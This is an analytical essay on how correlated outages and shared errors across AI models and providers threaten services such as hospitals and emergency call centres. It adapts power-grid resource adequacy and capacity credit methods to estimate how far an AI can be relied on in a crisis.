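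These defences can also fail. On 2 June 2026, a configuration change caused one of OpenAI's internal services to connect repeatedly to a system it shared with several others, using up that system's capacity. The component that checks rate limits then failed too, and Codex rejected customers for exceeding limits they had not reached, according to OpenAI.

### Suppliers that customers cannot see

On 3 September, Claude and Grok both depended partly on Memphis, so a hospital with Claude as its main AI service and Grok as its backup would have had suppliers that were less independent than they appeared. Anthropic's lease was public, but a customer would still have needed to know how much of Claude's workload ran there and whether other sites could take it over.

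Two earlier failures of ordinary IT show how such sharing can stay hidden for longer. On 12 June 2025, a faulty update to Google Cloud's usage limits spread around the world within seconds. Blank fields in the update crashed the software that checks requests to Google's services, and many of those services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare's main network stayed up, but one of its storage services, Workers KV, relied on another company's storage, which failed along with Google Cloud. Tauschek reports that several Cloudflare products stopped working properly for two hours and 28 minutes, including its login service and Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers. A customer who had bought from both Google and Cloudflare to avoid depending on either could have lost service from both.

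In the October 2025 outage in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, the database service lost its network address because two automated processes interfered with each other. The failure spread to the systems that start servers, distribute traffic and check logins, and disruption lasted more than 14 hours. Extra availability zones were little help because the fault affected services that the whole region shared. The outage disrupted both ChatGPT and Slack, which many companies use for internal messages, so a team could have lost its AI assistant along with the tool it would have used to organise a workaround.

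Suppliers to AI companies caused at least two of the companies' outages in summer 2026. On 23 July an infrastructure provider's routine maintenance affected more network equipment than intended and cut traffic to and from one region that OpenAI used. After service began to recover, the provider's automatic protection against malicious floods of traffic dropped OpenAI's traffic in other regions too. The two disruptions lasted nearly seven hours in total, according to OpenAI, which did not name the provider. On 28 August Anthropic blamed "an upstream cloud provider", also unnamed, for problems with two Claude products. Customers could not tell from these statements whether the two companies shared a supplier.

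Even a small share of failures with a common cause can greatly increase the time two services are down together. A dispatch system might use OpenAI's API and switch to Claude's when OpenAI's fails. At the published uptimes, both would be down together for about a minute and a half a year if their failures were independent. If a tenth of the OpenAI API's downtime came from a supplier that also brought down Claude's, both would be down together for about half an hour a year. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers cannot assess this kind of risk unless providers explain their failures better.

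### Losses at hospitals, dispatch centres and freight firms

In their coverage of 3 September, Xinhua, ITPro and Ticong discuss chatbots, programming tools and office work, but give no example of a hospital, dispatch centre or freight firm that lost a service. The October 2025 outage came somewhat closer to such a case because it disrupted software for customer call centres, but Tauschek does not mention emergency lines.

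On 3 September, Duke University's IT department warned of problems with ChatGPT, Codex and any other application that relied on OpenAI's models (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026). At 14:33 it confirmed that the problems were over, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI had declared the incident resolved. A hospital might be similarly cautious about returning to an AI tool, which would make its outage longer than the provider's.

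The lack of examples is only weak evidence that these sectors lost little. When an AI scribe fails and appointments run late, probably nobody files an incident report. Outsiders would also have trouble detecting such a failure. Researchers studying the CrowdStrike outage could scan for hospital services that had stopped responding, but a record system may still respond normally when its AI features have failed.

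Hospitals and dispatch centres could measure the effect themselves by comparing consultation lengths, scan reporting times or call-handling times between 9:26 and 13:00 with those for the same hours on other Thursdays. Comparison with sites that used none of the affected models would help separate the effect of the outages from that of a busy morning, which would slow those sites too.

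## Models that make the same mistakes at the same time

When Claude and ChatGPT failed on 3 September, users saw error messages and knew they had to try something else. Users get no such warning when a model runs normally but gives a wrong answer. If many services use the same model, or different models with the same weakness, they can all be wrong at the same time while every status page shows normal operation. Crises make this more likely because they bring inputs that were rare or absent in the training data.

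Using a second model to check the first works only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Software engineers faced the same problem forty years ago.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s some aircraft and railway systems ran two programs that separate teams had written for the same task and compared the results. This method, called N-version programming, relies on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

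Knight and Leveson had twenty-seven students at two American universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. They then ran all the programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, each at its own rate, that would have happened only about 126 times. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

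The common faults involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already proposed an explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Define an input's difficulty as the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For two programs that different people wrote independently,

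P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the result for independent failures, and the second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which no program fails on 99% of inputs, but between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the other 1%, the hard inputs. The average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the figure for independent failures. The calculation is the same as for two services in the same heat wave, with hard inputs in place of crisis hours. If a crisis made hard inputs ten times as common, both programs would fail on 3.7% of inputs.

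Having several versions still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three of the 27 programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups did worse than some single programs. Cost used to be the main objection to the method. AI has made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one AI model writes all the versions, they will probably share more faults than the students' programs did.

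### How much agreement to expect

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right, so high agreement alone isn't evidence that they make the same mistakes. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two models with 50% accuracy and independent errors match on only 50%.

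A fair measure therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the two models with 90% accuracy matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Both would then be wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement. They applied it to 130 language models, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend isn't mainly due to good models failing only on those.

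That index does not show how often two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but these shared errors are just as harmful to a dispatcher comparing two models.

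*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. These correlations also need a baseline, because the paper measured each error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome of each question was the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any false belief. The figures therefore probably overstate how similarly the models go wrong.

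### Newer models and larger panels

The leaderboard models are now old, but newer models also fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 answered the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) incorrectly. A statistical model that used the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, and a few mistakes in the answer key would noticeably change the result.

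Correlations between pairs of models do not show how often three or more fail on the same question. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and any two are both wrong on 2%. All three fail together on 2% of questions if every pair shares the same 2%, but never if each pair shares a separate 2%.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared failures, because a few of the 67 models will usually guess right. Chen asked graduate-level science questions without offering a choice of answers, and on 12.7% of them every model was wrong. This open format is more relevant to emergency lines, since callers do not provide a list of possible answers.

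Voting does little good if most of the voters are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models judge the same set of about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

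Some pairs of models look nearly independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of its best-performing pair, a Claude and a Gemini model, had a correlation of 0.12, while those of another group of models averaged 0.90. The study used only 62 tasks, so the true correlation for the best-performing pair could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.13 and 0.36. Even so, the result suggests that a buyer should test particular pairs instead of assuming that all good models make the same mistakes.

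A low correlation is not enough, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how the chance that two models are both wrong depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors, r:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a hospital has two models check each other's work. Each is wrong in 10% of cases, and the correlation between their errors is r = 0.1, so both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 1.9% of cases. The hospital then replaces them with two newer models that are each wrong in 6% of cases, but with r = 0.5. Both are now wrong in 0.0036 + 0.5 × 0.0564 ≈ 3.2% of cases. Each model's error rate has fallen by 40%, but the rate of errors that neither model catches has risen by two-thirds.

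By the same formula, accuracy can matter more than diversity. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the verdicts were read another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so whether two models come from different families is a poor guide to how well one can check the other.

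### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

All these experiments used test questions. The first weeks of Covid-19 offer better evidence of how a real crisis can affect a widely used model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked a sepsis model from Epic, the health records company, in four hospital systems.

| | Three weeks before first Covid case | Three weeks after |
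|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain why a larger share of them triggered alerts. The total number of alerts also rose by 43%. The additional alerts probably came from Covid patients, since sending healthier patients home would not create any.

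Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because Covid can cause sepsis. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis largely around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could lead staff towards the wrong treatment. Nurses at the University of Michigan said they were getting too many alerts, and in April 2020 the university paused them, so the hospital lost the use of its AI during the crisis even though the servers were working.

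The increase was clear at most of the larger hospitals but varied among the smaller ones. Still, one new disease changed the output of one company's model at many hospitals within weeks, just when staff had the least time to investigate. A different sepsis tool might not have helped much, because the older rules that such models replaced rely on signs such as fever and rapid breathing, which Covid also causes.

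Epic overhauled its model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should make errors at different hospitals less alike in normal times. It would help less with another new disease, because no hospital would have past cases to train on.

### Forecasting a record

Hospitals, freight firms and grid operators plan around weather forecasts, so one bad forecast can leave all of them unprepared. AI models now produce very good forecasts. Google DeepMind's GraphCast model, published in 2023, beat the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures.

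*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared the European physics-based model with three AI models, GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and the Chinese model FuXi. The physics-based model was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecasting range. The AI models tended to predict temperatures too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin.

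The AI models came from different developers, but all were trained on the same reconstruction of past weather, ERA5. At temperatures nobody has recorded, an AI model has to extrapolate from its training examples, while a physics-based model calculates how air and heat move using equations that still hold. A forecast error of a few degrees could be critical for equipment with a sharp temperature limit, such as the old cooling units at Guy's Hospital.

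Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested extrapolation more directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed all Category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data of an AI model, FourCastNet, then had it forecast Category 5 storms. It predicted the storms but greatly underestimated their strength, at about Category 2. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast some of them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The danger is therefore greater for weather that is new to the whole world than for weather that is new to one region.

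These AI models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may do better. The European centre has run its own AI model alongside the physics-based one since February 2025, so forecasters can compare two methods with different weaknesses. But both models start from the same estimate of the current weather, so faulty observations could make both forecasts wrong in ways that comparing them would not reveal.

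### When every buyer gets the same wrong signal

Demand forecasts can also fail at many firms at once, because a shock changes what everybody buys. In May 2020, *MIT Technology Review* reported that within a week, the ten most popular search terms on Amazon in several countries had all become Covid-related products. Bulk orders disrupted the automated stock system of a company that supplied sauces to Indian shops.

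A simple forecasting rule shows how the damage can continue after the first rush. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs of rice a week and orders the average of its last four weeks' sales. Panic buying raises one week's sales to 300, so the shop orders 150 for the next week. But customers have full cupboards and buy only 50. If all shops use this rule, their distributor receives orders for 50% more rice than usual just as demand halves, and may use lorries to deliver rice when hospitals and shops need other goods more. Real forecasting models are more sophisticated, but they also learn from past sales.

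AI agents that read the news could adjust to it faster, or could all make the same mistake. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI agents traded a single asset and could see a signal of its true value. The price followed the true value more closely as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent comments claiming the signal was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline.

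The comments told the agents which way to adjust their estimates, so this was a severe test. But a false report that a port has closed could lead many freight firms' agents to book the same alternative route. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models reacted more alike, whether or not the same company had made them. Seven models are too few to establish a general trend, but the result fits what Goel and Kim found in tests of many more models.

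### One excellent model or several weaker ones

Using different models has a drawback if some of them are worse than the best one available. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that relying on a single algorithm does less harm than critics suppose. The paper is mainly about hiring, but some of its reasons apply more widely. For example, bias is easier to detect in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many, and a correction then reaches every user.

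Other reasons from hiring apply less well to emergency services. If the number of jobs is fixed, an algorithm that wrongly rejects one applicant leaves the job open for another, so the same number of people find work. An emergency service that gives heart attacks too low a priority may also send its ambulances to someone else, but helping that person does not make up for the harm to the patient who needed an ambulance most.

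Hedden and Raghavan's best argument is that everyone could share a combination of several algorithms. In their simulations of firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, a shared combination worked slightly better than having each firm use its own algorithm, and clearly better than sharing a single one. But the simulated algorithms made independent errors, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that real ones do not.

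Chen's results also show how hard it can be to benefit from several models. On one mix of tests, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and always choosing the right model to trust would have raised that to 96.7%. The automatic selection methods Chen tried achieved almost none of this gain. An emergency service has an easier task because it can send a dispatcher any case on which two models disagree. But a crisis may produce many such cases at once, and dispatchers could face the kind of backlog that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff.

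Whether diversity is worth a higher error rate depends on how much help is available when services fail. Suppose ten call centres each use a different model, and each model fails badly in 10% of disasters, independently of the others. On average, one centre fails per disaster. If all ten switch to a single model that fails in only 5% of disasters, the average falls to half a centre, but the chance that all ten fail together rises from one in ten billion to one in 20.

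If a national reserve team can cover two failed centres, ten different models leave an average of 0.08 centres per disaster without cover. The shared model leaves 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, nearly five times as many, even though half as many centres fail overall.

That advantage disappears if the different models share too many failures. Suppose half of each model's failures happen in disasters where all ten models fail. The average number of centres without cover then rises to 0.41, about the same as with the shared model, while twice as many centres fail overall. The experiments on language models suggest that shared failures are common, but they do not show how often different models would fail in the same disaster. Until someone measures this, a call centre has better reason to trust a backup that works in a different way, such as a fixed list of questions, than a model from another AI company.

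Using different models can also help people learn which is best. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to a single algorithm. In their simulations, groups that did not share information were collectively more likely to find the better of two options than one large group, which could give up on the better option after a run of bad luck. After a disaster, call centres with different models could compare their rankings to see which model had missed the fewest urgent calls.

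## Measuring how far an AI service can be relied on in a crisis

A manager who hires dispatchers to work alongside an AI model needs to know how many calls the AI will take in a disaster, which its annual uptime does not show. Electricity planners answer a similar question about power stations with resource adequacy modelling, which also works for a call centre with some changes. But for decades they assumed that power stations break down independently of one another, and two winter storms showed that this assumption could be badly wrong.

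### How planners decide whether a grid has enough power

Planners start with many years of hourly weather records. For each hour, they estimate customers' electricity use and the output of wind and solar farms in that weather. They then randomly choose which power stations have broken down, check whether the rest could meet demand, and repeat this thousands of times.

The loss-of-load expectation is the average number of days a year when the simulated grid runs short. PJM aims for 0.1, or one day in ten years. But a day when the grid is 100 MW short for an hour counts the same as a day when it is 10,000 MW short until midnight. Planners therefore also calculate expected unserved demand, the average amount of demand the grid fails to meet each year. NERC's threshold for high risk is 20 millionths of annual demand, according to *Stochastic Capacity Accreditation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues,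 2026).

The same simulation gives each power station's capacity credit, which is the amount of always-available capacity the station is equivalent to. A common version, effective load-carrying capability, is the extra demand the grid can serve after the station is added while staying as reliable as before.

According to *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (2026), the classical calculation assumes that each station's breakdowns are independent of the others' and that total available capacity is independent of demand. The paper describes the first assumption as defensible as a rough approximation, with corrections for common causes, and the second as untenable on a grid with a lot of wind and solar power.

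Estimates of a power grid's reliability that assume generators fail independently can be badly wrong in extreme weather. Suppose a small grid needs 750 MW and has ten 100 MW generators, each broken 5% of the time. The grid runs short when three or more are broken, which happens about 1% of the time if they fail independently. If a cold snap raises each generator's chance of being broken to 20%, the grid runs short 32% of the time during the cold snap.

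### Generators that failed together

In *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America*, Murphy, Apt and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested the assumption that generating units fail independently. They reconstructed the hourly history of about 8,000 units from 2012 to 2015. They then randomly shuffled blocks of each unit's record, which removes any link between units, and compared the result with the actual record. In most regions, far more capacity had failed at the same time than independent failures could explain, even after they excluded Hurricane Sandy and the very cold January of 2014.

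Temperature explains much of why generators fail together. In *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*, Murphy, Sowell and Apt used 23 years of records from 1,845 generators in the PJM power grid. In their model, a generator's chance of failing or recovering in the next hour depends on the temperature and on how much electricity the region is using. Gas and diesel generators did especially badly in the cold, and nuclear generators did especially badly in the heat.

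The model's predictions of weekly outages had a correlation of 0.47 with actual outages, compared with 0.15 for standard practice. For 2016 to 2018, which the researchers held out for testing, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.11. Standard practice would have resulted in too little reserve for about ten events and too much most of the rest of the time. The new model's largest misses were during Hurricane Sandy and the cold of 2014, when gas supplies also failed, and it had no variable for either cause.

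Texas experienced the consequences of such gaps in February 2021. Its grid operator, ERCOT, had expected to have 49.8% more capacity that winter than its forecast peak demand. ERCOT had also tested harsher scenarios, as FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) describes.

| | ERCOT's most extreme case | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW (estimate without power cuts and other reductions) |
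| Capacity out of service | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW (average over two days) |
| Result | 1,352 MW to spare | About 20,000 MW of customers cut off |

The 95th percentile of the outages ERCOT expected was 13,953 MW. ERCOT had a separate case for low wind but none that combined low wind with extreme demand and extreme outages. According to FERC and NERC, combining all three would have shown a deficit of 3,927 MW. The failures had shared causes. FERC found that, across Texas and its neighbours, freezing equipment accounted for 44.2% of them and fuel problems for 31.4%.

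Winter Storm Elliott caused generator failures over a much larger area in December 2022. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) reports that unplanned outages in the eastern United States peaked at 90,500 MW. Including stations that were already out of service, the total was over 127,000 MW, or 18% of the expected supply. Utilities in the south-east cut off more than 5,400 MW of customer demand. *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance* (2026) notes that cold caused widespread generator failures again in January 2026.

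### What a power station counts for now

Under the older rules, planners multiplied a station's capacity by the share of time it was in working order. A 100 MW gas turbine that was broken 5% of the time counted as 95 MW. PJM, MISO, the Southwest Power Pool and the British grid operator NESO have since moved to methods based on effective load-carrying capability.

PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) explains one such method. PJM first adjusts demand in its model until the grid just meets the standard of 0.1 days a year. It then adds a little of one type of resource and measures how far unserved demand falls, compared with adding the same amount of perfect capacity. A resource gets little credit if it works most of the year but tends to fail when the modelled grid runs short. The table compares selected ratings from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings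 for the 2026/2027 Base Residual Auction* and *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*.

| Resource | Credit for 2026/27 | Credit for 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% |
| Customers paid to use less | 74% | 91% |
| Coal | 84% | 85% |
| Gas turbine with a second fuel | 79% | 79% |
| Gas turbine | 68% | 67% |
| Four-hour storage | 57% | 59% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 34% |
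| Solar panels that follow the sun | 13% | 10% |

The two kinds of gas turbine are the most useful comparison for AI services. A turbine that can burn a second fuel gets 12 points more in 2028/29 than one that can't, probably largely because it can keep running when the gas supply fails.

A credit also depends on what else is on the grid. Wind farms did well on 7 January 2014 and worse the next day. As PJM adds more wind to its simulated grid, fewer of the shortages occur on the first day and more on the second, so the credit for wind falls. Demand also affects credits. POWER Magazine reported that data centres have pushed more of PJM's risk into winter because they draw power around the clock.

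Better accounting for failures can reduce the capacity a system needs to buy. Murphy, Lavin and Apt (2020), in *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability*, modelled PJM with failure rates that vary with temperature. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *Electric Transmission System Operators Could Benefit from Temperature-dependent Resource Adequacy Modeling* (2021), PJM could have cut its average reserve margin from 26.6% to 22.9% by setting monthly targets, because it needs much less reserve capacity in spring and autumn.

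The new ratings still rely heavily on past weather. Liu and colleagues object that most operators test a grid against particular historical years or average the results afterwards, even though investors have to build before they know what the weather will be. In their simulations of Texas, a method that plans for many possible kinds of weather at once left the least demand unserved. But they had only five years of data, which may not include the worst conditions.

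### An emergency call centre with an AI

Suppose an emergency call centre is in crisis for 1% of the year, or 87.6 hours, and receives 200 calls an hour during that time. Its staff can answer 120 calls an hour, and its AI can answer another 100. In normal hours, the staff can manage without the AI. The AI is down for 0.5% of the year, or 43.8 hours.

Whenever the AI is down in a crisis, 80 calls an hour go unanswered:

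unanswered calls a year = 87.6 × share of crisis hours with the AI down × 80

If the AI's outages are independent of crises, it is down for 0.5% of crisis hours and about 35 calls go unanswered. If the same 43.8 hours of downtime include 20% of the crisis hours, about 1,400 calls go unanswered, or 8% of all crisis calls.

To find the AI's capacity credit, imagine replacing it with extra dispatchers who are always there and who can answer C calls an hour. They would leave 80 − C calls unanswered in every crisis hour. They are worth as much as the AI if the yearly totals match:

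87.6 × (80 − C) = 1,400, so C ≈ 64

With independent outages, C is 79.6. A perfect AI would get 80 and not 100, since the centre never needs the other 20.

| Share of crisis hours with the AI down | Unanswered calls a year | Capacity credit (calls an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 35 | 79.6 |
| 5% | 350 | 76 |
| 20% | 1,400 | 64 |
| 50% (all downtime falls in crises) | 3,500 | 40 |

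The AI has an uptime of 99.5% in every row. If each normal hour brings 60 calls, NERC's threshold for high risk would correspond to about 11 unanswered calls a year, and even the first row would exceed it.

The choice of definition changes the result. A planner could instead define the credit as the number of extra crisis calls an hour the centre could receive with the AI while leaving no more unanswered than the staff alone do now. By that measure the credit is 99.5 for independent outages and 80 for the correlated ones. The AI's value falls by a fifth under both definitions, but one supplier's 80 and another's 64 could describe identical products if the suppliers used different definitions.

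PJM's way of rating the next addition is useful if the centre is considering a second AI of the same size. If the second AI fails in exactly the same hours as the first, its credit is zero, because it is down whenever the centre is short and the centre does not need it the rest of the time. If it is also down for 20% of crisis hours, but independently of the first, both are down for 4% of them, and unanswered calls fall from 1,400 to 280. If half of each AI's crisis downtime comes from shared causes (a beta factor of 0.5), about 770 calls go unanswered.

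### Neighbours as reserves

Grids also count on imports, and a call centre can pass calls to the next county. Both arrangements work best when only one side is in trouble. During Elliott, a Kentucky utility had to order rolling blackouts, partly because imports fell short and a group of utilities withdrew reserves it normally shares. Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) traced both problems to the neighbouring grids, which had lost power stations just as their own demand was rising.

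Hospitals provide the best measurements of how one service's failure affects its neighbours. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit four hospitals in San Diego County that together handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. They lost ordinary IT, such as patient records and imaging, rather than AI. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments whose own systems were working normally, comparing the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks of disruption and the four weeks after that.

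| Two neighbouring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median stay of patients admitted to hospital | 614 min | 822 min | 680 min |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
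| Median time from arrival to brain scan, suspected strokes | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |

The neighbouring departments took in 925 more patients than in the previous four weeks, but 202 more people left without being seen. Staff therefore saw about 723 more patients, and counting all 925 as served would overstate the departments' help by more than a quarter. Staff still seem to have protected the most urgent patients, since patients with suspected strokes got scans as quickly as before.

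Hospitals can also ask ambulances to go elsewhere for a while. Across the county, the median daily total of these diversions rose from 27 to 47 hours. Diversion relieves one hospital by adding to the load on others, so it stops working if they all do it.

The study had no comparison group, and the attack probably did not cause the whole increase. Daily visits were still 10% above their earlier level after the hospitals had recovered, which suggests that demand was rising anyway. Visits during the attack were 15% above the earlier level, but 10% above the average of the periods before and after. For ambulance arrivals, the increases were 35% and 29%. Dameff and colleagues also had no data from the county's other two large hospital systems, which may have taken a larger or smaller share of the patients.

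Suppose a neighbouring centre can take 40 of the 80 calls an hour that the invented call centre leaves unanswered when its AI fails. If the neighbour is always available, unanswered calls fall from 1,400 to 700 a year. If the same crisis keeps it busy for three-quarters of the hours when the AI is down, they fall only to about 1,230. Sharing an AI supplier would make this worse, because both centres would lose their AI in the same hours.

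### The data an operator would need

The call centre's calculation needs hourly records of calls, staff on duty, AI performance, and outside conditions such as temperature and grid alerts. Most centres probably have the call records already, but it is harder to know when and why the AI failed.

The power industry has solved this for generators by making reporting compulsory. Since 2013, owners of almost all conventional units above 20 MW in the United States have had to tell NERC about nearly every failure, including partial ones that customers never notice. This produces about 500,000 records a year. Murphy and colleagues explain that earlier researchers had suspected correlated failures but could not get the data to test for them.

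The nearest equivalent for AI is *AIDA* (2026), a voluntary registry of outages at 30 AI and cloud providers from January 2025 to October 2026. It attributes 887 hours of disruption relevant to developers to OpenAI, 838 to Anthropic, 234 to xAI and 218 to Google. OpenAI's total is 5.5% of the period, while going by the company's own status page, its API was down for only 0.06% of the 90 days to early September 2026. The periods differ, but the gap probably arises mainly because the registry counts hours in which only some requests failed. Google's lower figure could reflect better service or less disclosure. Researchers could apply the shuffling test to such a registry to see whether providers fail together, but a call centre can't treat the totals as the chance that its own requests will fail.

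The centre should therefore log its own requests and check the responses. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that some companies that host AI models return an error message with a code that means success, or return an empty reply. A monitor that checks only the code would record the service as up. At some of these companies, nearly 5% of responses were very slow, compared with under 0.3% at others. A late transcript may be no use to a dispatcher.

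AI services also need separate records of repair times. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft's services, found that the time engineers took to deal with incidents differed significantly between language-model services and other cloud services. Infrastructure was the main cause of the incidents, so an operator can learn something about AI outages from the data centers' power and cooling.

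### What stress tests and drills can add

A centre can test how its AI would behave in a disaster without waiting for a dozen of them. With the supplier's agreement, it can replay the recorded calls of a past storm at two or three times the original rate and see at what point the AI slows down or starts to reject requests. This would test the figure of 100 calls an hour.

Switching the AI off for an hour on an ordinary day would test whether staff can handle 120 calls an hour without it, if the centre adds enough practice calls to keep everyone busy. If dispatchers who have grown used to the AI can manage only 100, unanswered calls rise from 1,400 to about 1,750 a year.

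Tabletop exercises are cheaper but measure less. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a command-post exercise that simulated a ransomware attack at a German university hospital. The organisers knew of no earlier exercise of this kind at a large German hospital. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it cannot show how many patients an hour the wards can handle using paper records. The organisers withheld some details to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but makes it harder for hospitals to pool their results.

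The share of crisis hours in which the AI will be down is the hardest input to test. One approach is to estimate it separately for each hazard. Suppose half of the centre's crisis hours come from heat, 30% from storms and 20% from cyber incidents, and engineers judge that the AI would be down for 10%, 20% and 45% of those hours respectively:

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.20

Each of the three judgements is easier to check than the total. For example, the supplier's cooling limits and generator tests provide evidence about the first two. The sum also shows that cyber incidents cause nearly half of the expected loss, although they make up only a fifth of the crisis hours.

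### Where calls differ from megawatt-hours

A planner should at least calculate unanswered urgent calls separately, because emergency calls range from a blocked drain to a child who is not breathing. Grid models usually treat all unserved demand alike; Liu and colleagues, for example, price every lost megawatt-hour at $15,000. If 10% of calls are life-threatening and the centre misses calls at random, the 1,400 unanswered calls include 140 life-threatening ones. If the centre sorts calls perfectly, it misses none of these, because the staff can easily handle 20 urgent calls an hour. But the AI may be what sorts the calls, in which case the centre loses its sorting and its capacity together.

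Unserved electricity demand also mostly disappears, whereas callers who don't get through ring again, so a shortage in one hour can add to the load in the next. The simple calculation leaves out these repeat calls, and a simulation that follows individual calls would have to include them.

Wrong answers are a bigger problem, because the method counts every call the AI takes as served. The AI takes about 5,600 calls a year during the 80% of crisis hours when it is up. If it ranks 2% of them wrongly, the centre fails another 112 callers. Some of them may be worse off than if nobody had answered, since they will wait for an ambulance that is not coming instead of trying another number.

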